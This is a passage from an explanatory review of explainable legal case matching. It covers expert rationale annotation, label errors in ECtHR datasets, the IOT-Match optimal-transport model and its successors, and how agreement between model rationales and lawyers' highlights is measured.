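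On ELAM, this raised the accuracy of the best existing matcher from 0.755 to 0.823. However, no lawyers took part. Huang and colleagues simulated them by taking the key sentences that ELAM's experts had marked and removing 10% at random. These simulated lawyers never marked an irrelevant sentence or had their own view of what mattered. The experiment shows that a matcher improves when it receives most of the reference sentences. It doesn't show that the improvement came from tacit knowledge, or that it would persist under the kind of disagreement found in RaVE.

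RaVE itself contains a little evidence for this idea. According to Xu and colleagues, experts often approach a new case by drawing on their experience of similar ones, and this may matter more than whether they know the particular case. Two lawyers given the same guidelines on what to mark can still draw on different experience.

### When the label is wrong

An error in a case's label can make an expert's correct rationale look wrong. Some of these errors come from HUDOC, where the RaVE researchers found inconsistent information about the allegations in about a quarter of the 50 cases they sampled. They corrected their own cases, but a larger dataset built automatically from HUDOC would contain the same errors. If an allegation were missing from the label, a lawyer who marked the facts behind it would appear to be marking irrelevant text.

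Namazov and colleagues found a more serious problem in a 2019 ECtHR dataset. Its training set labelled 3,549 cases as non-violations, but only 652 of them (18%) were. In 2,612 of the others, the Court had declared the application inadmissible, so it never decided whether the state had violated a right. It may have rejected the application because the applicant had not first used the remedies available in the national courts.

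Some cases in which the Court found a violation also had the wrong label in the dataset, because the recorded conclusion lacked keywords such as "violation". For instance, a conclusion might mention only an award of damages, which implies a violation.

An expert asked to explain why the Court found no violation in an inadmissible case would have to invent a reason. A model trained on cases mislabelled in this way could learn to recognise applications that fail on procedure, and its highlights would then look odd to a lawyer expecting reasons about human rights. In the training set of the 2021 dataset, however, 726 of the 762 non-violation labels were correct.

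To get cleaner labels, Namazov and colleagues collected new data up to December 2025 and worked with a legal expert on rules for filtering it. They had 15,221 violations and only 1,573 non-violations. They also removed cases in which the Court found the same article both violated and not violated, for example because the state had met one of the article's requirements and breached another. This makes the labels clearer but excludes cases in which a good explanation would be especially useful.

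In case matching, where the label is itself an annotator's judgement, the only way to check it is to ask another lawyer.

### One answer or several?

When experts disagree, researchers can settle on one answer or keep the different answers, and they have nearly always settled on one. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed legal machine learning datasets and found that all of them removed every trace of disagreement. The publications often contained little information about how the researchers arrived at the "gold standard".

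A single answer is simpler to train and score a model against, and it can remove mistakes that nobody would defend. The study of EU legislation shows both this benefit and its limits. Two or three students independently marked each of 200 provisions. They then learned where they disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could change their own answers. Finally, one of the researchers corrected any conflicting answers that he thought broke the guidelines.

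| Category | First attempt | After the students' revisions | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The scores are Cohen's kappa for references and Krippendorff's alpha for the others. Many of the disagreements about prohibitions seem to have been slips, since the students corrected them without seeing anyone else's answer. But their agreement about rights fell slightly after they reconsidered.

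The arbiter was supposed to remove only errors and leave genuine disagreements alone. But agreement after arbitration was so high that the researchers thought he had more likely applied his own interpretation of the guidelines. A high score after arbitration may therefore mainly reflect the arbiter's own consistency.

Discussion is another way to reach one answer. *Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023) used it instead of having a senior expert resolve disagreements. Nine Italian law professionals negotiated the guidelines in three meetings before dividing judgments into sections such as claims, reasoning and decision. They became more certain of their work and more satisfied with it. However, the paper also cites an experiment outside law in which pairs of annotators negotiated their guidelines. Agreement improved within each pair but dropped sharply between people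 from different pairs, so discussion may strengthen a group's own habits without improving its answers.

With majority voting, no one person settles disagreements between experts. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) tested it on descriptions of legal problems that members of the public had sent to an Australian charity. About five practising lawyers read each description, chose the relevant areas of law and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The researchers trained one model on the words that a majority had highlighted and another on every lawyer's highlights separately.

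With BERT, majority voting was better at finding exact passages (an F1 score of 18.2% against 11.8%), but the two methods were almost equal at finding individual words (53.0% against 52.8%). With a stronger language model, DeBERTaV3, the difference nearly disappeared for exact passages as well (19.0% against 18.2%). The practical benefit of merging the highlights may therefore shrink as models improve.

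Voting also needs enough experts. With only two, a strict majority keeps only what both marked. In RaVE, that would discard more than half of what each lawyer typically highlighted, including passages that one of them had good reasons to consider important.

Whether to keep several answers depends on why people disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study outside law in which disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators rather than random error. If the same is true of lawyers, averaging their answers hides real differences in how they read cases. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), whose first author also led the RaVE study, goes further and treats human variation as worth preserving for its own sake.

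But *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), also about texts outside law, attributes disagreement to difficulties that annotators, even subject experts, share in interpreting texts and applying the rules. Such disagreement is a reason to improve the rules before deciding whose answer to keep. The RaVE lawyers' trouble with subsidiary allegations looks like an example.

For legal rationales, it is probably better to give experts the missing information, let them correct their own slips, and then keep each expert's marks separately. The disagreements that remain are particularly worth preserving in law, because opposing lawyers are supposed to find different facts important. Other researchers can still compute a majority or appoint an arbiter later, but they can't recover two lawyers' separate opinions from a dataset that stores only one.

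Adding a second expert roughly doubles the cost of annotating each case, so a project with a fixed budget has to choose between more cases and more opinions about each one. A good compromise would be to have a second expert mark a random sample of the cases. This would at least show how much the reference rationales would differ if another lawyer had marked them.

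## How does a model produce rationales for a match?

A program can choose its rationales before or after it predicts the label. A select-then-predict model picks passages from the two judgments, then predicts the label from those passages alone. In post-hoc attribution, a trained model predicts the label from the full text of both judgments, and a separate procedure then scores each passage by how much it influenced the prediction.

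The simplest attribution method is to delete a sentence and run the model again. If deleting the finding that Zhou forged an identity card lowers the probability of "partially matched" from 0.8 to 0.5, that sentence scores 0.3. This works with almost any matcher and needs no expert annotations. But it scores sentences one at a time, so it doesn't show that Zhou's forgery corresponds to Ruan's. To find such links, researchers would have to delete sentences in pairs, one from each judgment, and check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Ruan's and Zhou's judgments have 128 such pairs.

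In a select-then-predict model, the passages left out can't affect the label directly, so a reader at least knows which text the prediction came from. But if the selector misses an important sentence, the rest of the model can't use it. The selector also reads both judgments in full, so it may still choose passages for bad reasons.

Yu and colleagues published IOT-Match, a select-then-predict model, together with ELAM. They describe IOT-Match as the first explainable model for legal case matching. IOT stands for inverse optimal transport, the method the model uses to learn from the experts' links between sentences.

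### Pairing sentences by optimal transport

IOT-Match first uses a version of BERT trained on Chinese legal text to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. A second network takes the embeddings of a sentence and its neighbours and predicts the sentence's role, such as key circumstance or focus of dispute. It learns the roles from the experts' sentence labels.

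The model then identifies which sentences in the two judgments correspond. It uses optimal transport, which considers all the pairs together to avoid matching one sentence with too many others. If the model instead paired each sentence with the most similar one in the other case, a stock phrase such as "should be punished according to law" might be matched with half the sentences in the other judgment.

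Optimal transport is usually illustrated as moving piles of earth into holes at the lowest total cost. Here the piles are the sentences of one case and the holes are the sentences of the other. If the first case has M sentences and the second has N, each pile holds 1/M of the earth and each hole has room for 1/N. The more two sentences differ, the higher the cost of moving earth between them. The solution, called the transport plan, is a grid showing how much earth, or "mass", moves between each pair of sentences, with a large entry indicating a strong link.

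IOT-Match calculates the costs as

C = εC^r + C^s

C^s is the semantic distance between the two sentences, calculated from their embeddings. C^r is 1 if the model predicts that both sentences are rationales with the same role, and 0 otherwise. ε is negative, which lowers the total for sentences with the same legal role.

The model then looks for the plan that minimises

Σ a(m, n) · c(m, n) + γ Σ a(m, n) · log a(m, n)

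The first sum is the total cost of transport. The second is an entropy term, which spreads the mass over more pairs and makes the problem much faster to solve. The method for solving it, Sinkhorn scaling, has three steps:

1. Calculate exp(−c/γ) for every pair.
2. Rescale each row of the grid so that it has the right total, then do the same for each column.
3. Repeat the second step until the rows and columns are both right.

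Suppose each judgment has only two sentences, one stating the facts and one giving the court's finding. Each case's facts happen to be worded slightly more like the other case's finding than like its facts. The semantic cost is 0.5 for sentences with the same role and 0.4 for sentences with different roles, and γ is 0.1. The first step gives exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067 for each same-role pair and exp(−4) ≈ 0.0183 for each cross-role pair. Each row adds up to 0.025 but should add up to 0.5, so every entry must be about 20 times larger. The columns then have the right totals too, so the calculation is finished.

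| | Cost without discount | Mass | Cost with ε = −0.3 | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each same-role pair | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.2 | 0.440 |
| Each cross-role pair | 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.4 | 0.060 |

Without the discount, 73% of the mass links facts to findings. With it, 88% links facts to facts and findings to findings.

The discount depends on the sentences' roles but not on which law is involved. A finding that one defendant possessed methamphetamine and a finding that another possessed guns are both constitutive elements, so the pair gets the full discount. Going by ELAM's averages, roughly 60 of the 265 possible sentence pairs in two cases share a role, while the experts link only about three. The model therefore has to rely on semantic distance to narrow down the pairs that share a role.

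### Learning the costs from the experts' links

Inverse optimal transport looks for costs that would produce an observed plan, whereas ordinary optimal transport finds a plan from known costs. Similarly, someone who sees which warehouses supply which shops can guess which routes are cheap. In IOT-Match, the observed plan is the experts' alignments. During training, the model calculates a plan from its current costs, compares it with those alignments, and adjusts the costs to bring the two closer.

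The main penalty is the sum of −log a(m, n) over the pairs that the experts linked. If experts had linked the two same-role pairs in the example, the penalty would be 4.01 without the discount and 1.64 with it. The lowest possible value is 1.39, when all the mass is on those two pairs. The researchers choose ε themselves, so training reduces the penalty by changing how the model measures semantic distance and predicts roles. A second term lowers the cost of pairs with the same predicted role. (Yu and colleagues write that this term also raises the cost of pairs with different roles, but their formula leaves those pairs out.)

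Pairs the experts did not link add nothing to the main penalty. This is useful because the experts probably missed some correspondences. When the model finds one of these, the penalty rises only if that leaves less mass for the pairs the experts did link.

This may partly explain why IOT-Match needs few alignment labels. Yu and colleagues trained it with different shares of ELAM's alignments, from none to all of them. With only 10 to 20%, it extracted rationales almost as accurately as with the full set. After training with 10%, its links between Ruan's and Zhou's judgments were sparse and agreed well with the experts' links, while two competing methods linked sentences throughout the grid.

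That could save a lot of expert time, but the experiment reduced only the alignments. The model still learned roles from the experts' sentence labels, so someone would have to read every judgment and label each sentence.

### From links to a label

IOT-Match turns the transport plan into rationales by applying a threshold to the mass of each pair. Rationales in pairs that meet the threshold are pro rationales, and the others are con rationales.

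The threshold is hard to set because the mass on each pair depends on the length of the judgments. If the mass were spread evenly over the 128 pairs in Ruan's and Zhou's cases, each pair would hold about 0.008. Yu and colleagues searched for ELAM's threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, but any threshold below about 0.008 would count every pair in this even plan as a link, even though the plan is uninformative. The same threshold is also stricter for longer judgments, because each sentence holds less mass.

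The model next writes three explanations, using a separate text generator for each. Yu and colleagues trained one generator on the experts' explanations for matches, one on those for partial matches and one on those for mismatches. Each generator receives the selected sentences, with markers showing their roles and whether they are pro or con. For Ruan and Zhou, one generator explains why the cases match, another why they partly match, and the third why they don't.

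A final network scores each explanation alongside the rationales from both cases. It combines the three scores into probabilities for the three labels, and the program outputs the most probable label and the explanation with the highest score. Explanations for the same label tend to have the same form, so the network could learn to recognise stock phrases regardless of whether they fit the cases. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty that applies when a pair's rationales fit its own explanation less well than they fit explanations from other pairs with the same label.

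The final network receives the rationales and the explanations as input, but not the links between sentences. The links can affect the label only through the pro and con markers given to the generators, which can change the text of the explanations. A judge who sees a line joining the two forgery findings might assume that this link produced the label, which is possible but not guaranteed by the design.

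Yu and colleagues also train the selector before the other parts, so it gets no feedback on whether its choices help predict the match label. It learns to choose sentences like those that experts mark. In *Rationalizing Text Matching*, Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020) also align passages by optimal transport, but in non-legal texts. They train the whole model together on the prediction task, so it can learn without alignment labels. Its links should therefore reflect what helps the prediction, and may differ from those a human reader would make.

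### Sentences with no counterpart

Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the mass, including that of irrelevant sentences. Each of Zhou's eight sentences holds 0.125 of the mass, and each of Ruan's sixteen holds 0.0625. The sentence about Zhou's probation has no counterpart in Ruan's case, but its mass must still be split between at least two of Ruan's sentences.

The scores of the correct links are also limited. The link between the two forgery findings can hold at most 0.0625 of the mass, because Ruan's finding has only that much, and the same is true of the link between the confessions. The two links that the experts drew can hold at most 12.5% of the mass together, so at least 87.5% must go to pairs that they did not link. IOT-Match later removes much of this by applying the threshold and discarding sentences that it classifies as non-rationales, but by then the irrelevant sentences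 have already affected how the mass is distributed.

Partial transport solves this by moving only some of the mass. *Optimal Partial Transport based Sentence Selection for Long-form Document Matching* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives every sentence a mass of 1 and moves a fixed fraction of the shorter document's total. Moving a quarter of the mass of Zhou's eight sentences would move 2 units, exactly enough to fill the two links the experts drew. But the plan would favour the links with the lowest transport cost, which might be different ones.

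The researchers tested their method, OPT-Match, on citations between scientific papers and on plagiarism. On the plagiarism data, where documents average 47 sentences, a BERT-based matcher had an accuracy of 66.28% with full transport and 89.09% when only a quarter of the mass moved. Swanson and colleagues' method, which adds dummy sentences to absorb unmatched mass, reached 87.86%. On one set of citation data, where texts average nine sentences, moving only a quarter of the mass raised accuracy much less, from 95.27% to 96.85%. None of these texts are legal, but the judgments in eCAIL average 124 sentences, so partial transport could noticeably improve accuracy there.

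Requiring a fixed fraction of the mass to be matched still forces links between two cases that have nothing in common. Unbalanced transport can avoid this by adding a penalty for unmatched mass. If the penalty is 0.3, it favors a link with a transport cost of 0.2 but not one with a cost of 0.4, so two unrelated judgments can have no links. The penalty can also vary by sentence. For legal cases, it could be low for routine procedural text and high for a finding of guilt.

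### How accurately IOT-Match labels pairs

Yu and colleagues tested IOT-Match on 500 pairs from ELAM and 750 from eCAIL, and averaged the results of ten training runs. On ELAM, it labeled 73.87% of the pairs correctly. The best competing method, which compares the two cases paragraph by paragraph and uses the highest similarity, labeled 71.86% correctly, or about ten fewer pairs.

On eCAIL, IOT-Match reached 82.00%, compared with 73.33% for its best competitor. The larger gain makes sense because rationales make up a much smaller share of the text in eCAIL than in ELAM, so a good selector can remove far more of it.

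But the competing legal matchers learned only from the match labels, while IOT-Match also learned from the sentence labels, the alignments and the explanations. This advantage matters especially on eCAIL, where the match label is a count of shared tags and the selector learns to find the tagged sentences. It's therefore hard to know how much of the improvement came from optimal transport and how much from the extra labels.

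Better selection would probably help a good deal. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with simulated lawyers, IOT-Match's accuracy on ELAM rose from 73.2% to 81.0%.

### Bringing in the law itself

The articles of the criminal law help to tell a drug offence from a gun offence, while a discount for sentences with the same role does not. *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Graph Optimal Transport* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends IOT-Match to use these articles. Its model, GEIOT-Match, builds a graph that connects cases to law articles. To compare two cases, the model takes the part of the graph that belongs to each one, finds the rationales there and aligns them, again by inverse optimal transport.

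Huang and colleagues compared GEIOT-Match with several other matchers:

| | Accuracy on ELAM | Accuracy on eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with no examples | 47.0% | 34.9% |
| BERT-PLI, which compares paragraphs | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| IOT-Match | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| GEIOT-Match | 75.5% | 83.7% |

The graph version was better by two or three percentage points. Sun and colleagues report that it also outperformed earlier methods at extracting rationales and generating explanations.

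Xu and colleagues designed their 2025 matcher, LCM-LAI, to work without rationale labels, which they consider too expensive and too specific to one legal system. Their model learns to predict which law articles apply to the facts of each case. In the process, it gives every sentence a list of scores, one for each article. Two sentences count as legally similar if their lists are similar. A sentence about drugs in one defendant's safe should score highly for Article 348, and a sentence about guns in another's should score highly for Article 128, so the two would count as legally dissimilar despite their similar wording.

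Predicting the applicable articles also removes the need to supply them as input, a requirement Xu and colleagues criticise in an earlier matcher. Judges often look for similar cases because they haven't yet decided which articles apply.

LCM-LAI's scores could explain a match well, because "both sentences point to Article 348" is a reason a lawyer would recognise. But Xu and colleagues measured only how well the model matches and retrieves cases, not whether it emphasises the sentences that ELAM's experts marked.

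### Retrieval systems that write out facts and reasons

GPT-3.5's poor results in Huang and colleagues' comparison are weak evidence about current language models, which are far stronger and can read a whole judgment and restate its facts and reasoning. Some recent retrieval systems use them to do this before comparing cases.

*ReaKase-8B* describes a system that prepares each Canadian case as follows:

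1. GPT-5 summarises the background in 50 words.
2. A simple rule collects the legal issues by taking every sentence of the judge's analysis that contains a placeholder for a removed citation.
3. Other software extracts relations from the facts and issues, such as "claimant, filed, an appeal".
4. GPT-5 receives all of this and the final judgment, and explains in 100 words how the judgment follows.

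An embedding model then turns the facts, issues, relations and reasoning into a single list of numbers, and the system retrieves the cases whose numbers are most similar.

The written reasoning helps only a little. One of the paper's measures, which has a maximum of 100, is higher when the first relevant case is nearer the top of the results. On the COLIEE 2022 data, the original embedding model scored 26.7. A version trained for the task using only the facts and issues scored 50.7, and adding the relations and the reasoning raised this to 52.7. On the 2023 data, the three scores were 25.8, 44.9 and 48.1.

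The reasoning also explains why each case ended as it did, not why two cases match. GPT-5 writes it for one case at a time, before any comparison, so a lawyer would have to compare the two explanations to work out how the cases are similar. In the paper's example about duress, the reasoning for the query case includes the test of imminent peril. The reasoning for the matching case covers duress but leaves out that test, even though the test is supposed to be what the two cases share.

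This method would also be hard to use on a pending case, because there would be no judgment for GPT-5 to explain. The rule for finding issues also relies on citations to mark the right sentences, and a lawyer who is still looking for precedents may not have any citations.

*Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (Arulanandam and de Silva, 2026) uses a language model to divide each judgment into facts, issues, decision and reasoning. The system first collects up to 1,000 candidates by comparing whole documents. It then compares facts with facts, reasoning with reasoning and so on, and adds up the results using weights chosen to give the best ranking. The top result was relevant for 30.5% of queries, compared with 26.6% when the system compared only whole documents. The real gain may be smaller, because the researchers measured it on the same development data they used to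 choose the weights.

When the system compares meanings, it gives reasoning a weight of 0.371, facts 0.326, the decision 0.269 and issues only 0.035. A lawyer might be surprised that the disputed issues count for so little. Since the ranking score is a weighted sum, the system could accurately explain a result's ranking by showing exactly how much each section contributed.

A language model writes one to three sentences about each top-ranked case and labels the case as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a party's position. Both are useful to a lawyer, especially the label, which could help identify cases that the other side might cite. But the model writes them after the cases are ranked, so the ranking cannot depend on them.

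Of these legal systems, only IOT-Match and GEIOT-Match have results for how well they extract rationales. Both retrieval papers measure only whether the right cases appear near the top of the results, and their reference answers list relevant cases without marking passages. COLIEE's entailment task identifies supporting paragraphs, so researchers could use it to check whether the section that Arulanandam and de Silva's system displays contains the right one. To judge the written reasons, they would still need a lawyer to read both cases.

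## How is agreement with expert rationales measured?

Researchers usually evaluate a model's rationales by counting how many an expert also marked. They turn that count into a score in several ways, and the choice can make the same highlights seem much better or worse.

The ten-sentence judgment from the kappa example also works with a model in place of the second expert. The expert and the model each mark four sentences, with two in common.

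- **Precision** is the share of the model's sentences that the expert also marked: 2/4 = 0.50.
- **Recall** is the share of the expert's sentences that the model found: 2/4 = 0.50.
- **F1** is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.50 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low.
- **Intersection over union** is the number of shared sentences divided by the number that either of them marked: 2/6 = 0.33.

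For a single case, intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank two models the same way. Accuracy and kappa can give a different ranking. Accuracy is the share of the ten sentences that the model and the expert either both marked or both left unmarked.

| What the model marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intersection over union | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
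| Four sentences, two of them right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Two sentences, both right | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| All ten sentences | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

A model that highlights the whole judgment doesn't help a reader, but it gets a higher F1 than the model with two correct highlights and two incorrect ones. A model that highlights nothing has the same accuracy as the model with two correct highlights. Only kappa gives a zero to both the model that highlights everything and the one that highlights nothing. An F1 or accuracy score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of those two models.

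### Scoring the links between two cases

In case matching, researchers can also compute F1 for alignments. They count a link as correct only if the model chose the right sentence in both cases. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable similar case matching framework for legal applications*, did this with 1,000 pairs of Chinese cases from the 2022 CAIL contest. (Yu and colleagues offered ELAM to the contest, according to *IOT Match*, the code page for their model. But most judgments in the contest data have only three to seven marked sentences, against an average of 12 in ELAM, so scores on the two aren't comparable.)

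In one of these pairs, courts convicted two defendants of illegally organising other people to sell their blood. The experts linked the facts of one case to the facts of the other, and did the same for the findings of guilt and the confessions. This reading restores a sentence number that seems to be missing from the printed version of the second judgment. The contest's baseline program correctly labelled the pair a match, but it marked the first three sentences of each judgment and linked them in order, so it linked the first defendant's conviction to a sentence about the police seizing phones in the second case.

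| | Marked by experts | Marked by baseline | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the first case | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sentences in the second case | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Links | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The same thing happened across the dataset. On a scale of 0 to 100, the baseline scored 65.38 for its labels and 22.37 for its explanations, while the best version of Lin and colleagues' program scored 71.74 and 82.07. The explanation score is the average of the F1 for sentences and the F1 for links. The baseline was about six points worse at labelling pairs but about 60 points worse at giving the experts' grounds, so a good matching score is very weak evidence of good rationales.

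When the researchers tested the parts of their program separately, the part that finds sentences scored 92.08 and the part that links them scored 86.55. The second figure may overstate how well the program links sentences. The paper uses "macro-F1" for both an average over cases and an average over labels, and doesn't make clear which applies here. An average over labels would give half the weight to recognising pairs of sentences that don't correspond, which is easy because nearly all pairs don't.

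The contest also scores links only for pairs the experts labelled a match or a partial match, so a program loses no points on this part of the score for inventing links between mismatched cases.

### What does IOT-Match's accuracy count?

Yu and colleagues report that IOT-Match extracted rationales with an accuracy of 86.82% on ELAM and 96.26% on eCAIL. They write that they also use precision, recall and F1 for this task, but they give only accuracy. Neither the paper nor the code page defines what this accuracy counts.

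The accuracy probably counts individual sentences rather than pairs of sentences. IOT-Match learns to give each sentence a role, and Yu and colleagues explain its larger lead on ELAM by noting that ELAM has three types of rationale. Two average ELAM cases have about 265 possible sentence pairs, of which the experts link about three. If the accuracy counted pairs, a program that never linked any would score about 99%, much higher than IOT-Match.

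If accuracy is calculated over sentences, a program that marked no sentences as rationales would be about 90% accurate on eCAIL, because only 12 of the 124.1 sentences in an average case are rationales.

| | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| IOT-Match | 86.82% | 96.26% |
| Best competing method | 83.09% | 95.30% |
| IOT-Match with ordinary instead of inverse optimal transport | 83.09% | 90.97% |
| Marking every sentence | 74% | 10% |
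| Marking no sentence | 26% | 90% |

The last two rows assume that a sentence counts as correct if the model is right about whether it is a rationale. If the model must also get the role right, the easiest strategy on ELAM is to label every sentence a constitutive element, which would score about 37%.

On eCAIL, an accuracy of 96.26% means about 4.6 wrong sentences out of 124 per case, which is a lot when only 12 are rationales. If all the errors are missed rationales, IOT-Match finds only about 61% of the rationales, and its F1 is about 0.76. If they are all unnecessary highlights, its F1 is about 0.84. Either F1 would be respectable, but lower than 96% accuracy suggests. The version with ordinary optimal transport is barely more accurate than marking no sentences as rationales.

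IOT-Match makes about two errors per case on ELAM, where the cases are much shorter. Its score there is lower but arguably more impressive, especially if it includes the roles.

### Comparing written explanations

For written explanations, researchers often use ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

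Suppose the expert wrote "Both cases involve forging identity cards."

| Model's explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both cases involve forging bank cards." | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| "Each man made a false ID." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first explanation scores high even though it names the wrong kind of card and therefore the wrong offence, while the second gives the expert's reason and scores zero. The problem is worse in legal writing because so much of it is formulaic. If the experts used stock phrases for each label in ELAM, a model's explanation could share many words with the reference without mentioning anything specific to the two cases.

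On ELAM, IOT-Match's ROUGE-1 scores were 75.55% for matches, 73.64% for partial matches and 75.18% for mismatches. Yu and colleagues compared it with NILE and LIREx, two methods designed to explain how a pair of short texts is related. NILE scored between 69.93% and 73.40%, and LIREx between 70.97% and 74.15%. All three methods used the same underlying language model. A useful baseline would be the score of an expert's explanation against the explanation of a different pair with the same label. If that is also around 70%, most of the shared wording is boilerplate.

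The paper reports the same nine ROUGE scores for NILE on eCAIL as on ELAM, to two decimal places. One dataset covers crimes against public order and the other covers private loans, so this is almost certainly a copying error, and IOT-Match's reported lead over NILE on eCAIL is unusable. The error doesn't affect the comparison with LIREx, which IOT-Match outscored, most clearly on mismatches (91.21% against 74.46% for ROUGE-1). But the eCAIL references are mostly strings of tags, so a high score there means the model listed the right tags.

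Yu and colleagues also asked two annotators whether each generated explanation meant the same as the reference, using 50 random examples from each dataset.

| Explanations with the same meaning, out of 50 | NILE | LIREx | IOT-Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAM | 35 | 41 | 46 |
| eCAIL | 36 | 38 | 44 |

Human judgement is better evidence than ROUGE because a person can recognise a paraphrase. It also separates the methods more clearly. On ELAM, NILE trails IOT-Match by only two to five points on ROUGE-1, but by 11 explanations out of 50 in human judgement. IOT-Match's lead of five explanations over LIREx could easily be chance in a sample this small.

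The 46 is surprisingly high, though. IOT-Match labels only about 74% of ELAM pairs correctly, so it should get about 37 labels right in a random sample of 50. When it chooses the wrong label, it outputs an explanation for that label, which should rarely mean the same as the expert's. One possible reason is that the annotators saw the explanation written for the correct label, whichever label the model chose. The ROUGE scores, which the paper divides by label, may have the same problem. If so, both results measure how well the model explains an answer when given the correct label, and a lawyer using the model would see worse explanations.

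Newer work often adds measures that compare meaning. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, uses word overlap, expert ratings, and BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to score how similar two texts are. These two measures can score "made a false ID" and "forged an identity card" as similar, but they may do the same for "identity cards" and "bank cards", just as the language models in Xu and colleagues' example did for a safe full of drugs and a safe full of guns.

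Language models aren't yet a reliable substitute for lawyers in judging rationales either. Namazov and colleagues found at best fair agreement between several models and one legal expert on rationales for outcome classification, and even that result was uncertain because it came from only 30 documents.

### Models and experts on human rights cases

Three studies of ECtHR cases give a longer record of how well models agree with human reasons. None of them is about case matching, and all used BERT-related models, which are far weaker than the language models of 2026.

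In a 2021 study of allegations by Chalkidis and colleagues, one expert marked paragraphs in 50 cases. The researchers trained several select-then-predict models to choose about 30% of the paragraphs and predict from those. They preferred R-Precision to F1 because the models didn't all choose the same number of paragraphs. R-Precision ranks a model's paragraphs by confidence and takes as many from the top as the expert marked. If the expert marked four, the score is the share of the model's top four that the expert marked.

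The best model had an R-Precision of 53.6% and an F1 of 48.3%, compared with 35.1% and 30.2% for randomly chosen paragraphs. So roughly half of its top choices were right, when a third would have been right by chance. The models tended to mistake mentions of health problems and medical examinations for signs of torture, and mentions of appeals to higher courts for signs of unlawful detention, when nothing concrete supported the allegation.

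A model could miss some of the paragraphs the expert marked and still give a convincing explanation. The expert had marked every relevant fact, but when he reviewed his work, he thought that part of a rationale was often enough to justify an allegation. In those cases, low recall is a less serious fault than low precision.

Chalkidis and colleagues also built a cheaper reference from the paragraphs that judges cite in their decisions. It left out some facts the expert considered relevant and included some the judges cited only for technical reasons, such as a national court's rejection of the applicant's claims. The best model's R-Precision was 45.1% on this reference, compared with 30.2% for random choice. The models ranked in much the same order on both references, which is encouraging for researchers who can't afford an expert. However, most differences between models were small compared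 with the variation between training runs.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) used the same kind of court-cited paragraphs to test post-hoc attribution in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*. Their model predicted whether an article was violated, alleged but not violated, or not alleged. They scored each paragraph's influence in two ways. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each word as the input changes gradually from blank text to the real text. Contrastive Explanations masks a paragraph and measures how much this affects the model's prediction of one outcome over another.

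They then checked whether the judges were more likely to have cited paragraphs with higher scores. A rank correlation is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlations here were between 0.003 and 0.094 in size, and some were negative. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045. The court's reference only separates cited paragraphs from uncited ones, which limits how high the correlation can go. If judges cited 30% of the paragraphs, a perfect model would reach about 0.8 on one of the two correlation measures, still far above 0.094.

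The model also predicted some outcomes poorly, with an F1 of 78% for violations but only 17% for articles that were alleged and not violated. It's not surprising that its rationales differ from the court's when its prediction is wrong.

One of their examples shows that a highlight can fall on a relevant passage that supports the opposite outcome, a problem no overlap score would detect. A father in a custody dispute alleged an unfair trial, and the Court disagreed, as the model correctly predicted. Contrastive Explanations gave the top rank to a paragraph about the father's failure to submit the required documents, which the Court had cited and which helps to explain why he lost on this point. The second-ranked paragraph was about another person's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which, if anything, supports the father. The same could happen in case matching if a program highlighted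 Ruan's border crossing as a reason for a match.

For RaVE, Xu and colleagues compared the words highlighted by six models with those highlighted by each of the two lawyers, word by word. They counted a word as highlighted by a model if its Integrated Gradients score was above a threshold. Three of the models took the facts and a list of the alleged articles as input, and the other three also took the text of the article.

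| | Kappa with first lawyer | Kappa with second lawyer | Micro-F1 for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.114–0.116 | 0.092–0.094 | 65.5–66.0% |
| Facts and article text | 0.115–0.118 | 0.093–0.098 | 74.4–74.6% |

Giving the models the article's text made them much better at predicting the outcome, but their highlights were no closer to the lawyers'. The researchers conclude that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. The models may also have used the law better, but Integrated Gradients, the threshold or disagreement among the lawyers hid the improvement.

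The two lawyers had a kappa of only 0.24 with each other, so the models' kappa of about 0.1 put them roughly 40 to 50% of the way from chance to the level of a second lawyer. The lawyers' agreement is a much fairer target than perfect agreement with one person, which would be a kappa of 1, but it isn't a strict upper limit. A model that marked only the passages both lawyers considered important could agree with each of them better than they agree with each other.

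### Text units, length and thresholds

It is tempting to conclude that the models of 2021 agreed with lawyers better than those of 2023. When a model and an expert mark the same number of units, kappa can be calculated from precision:

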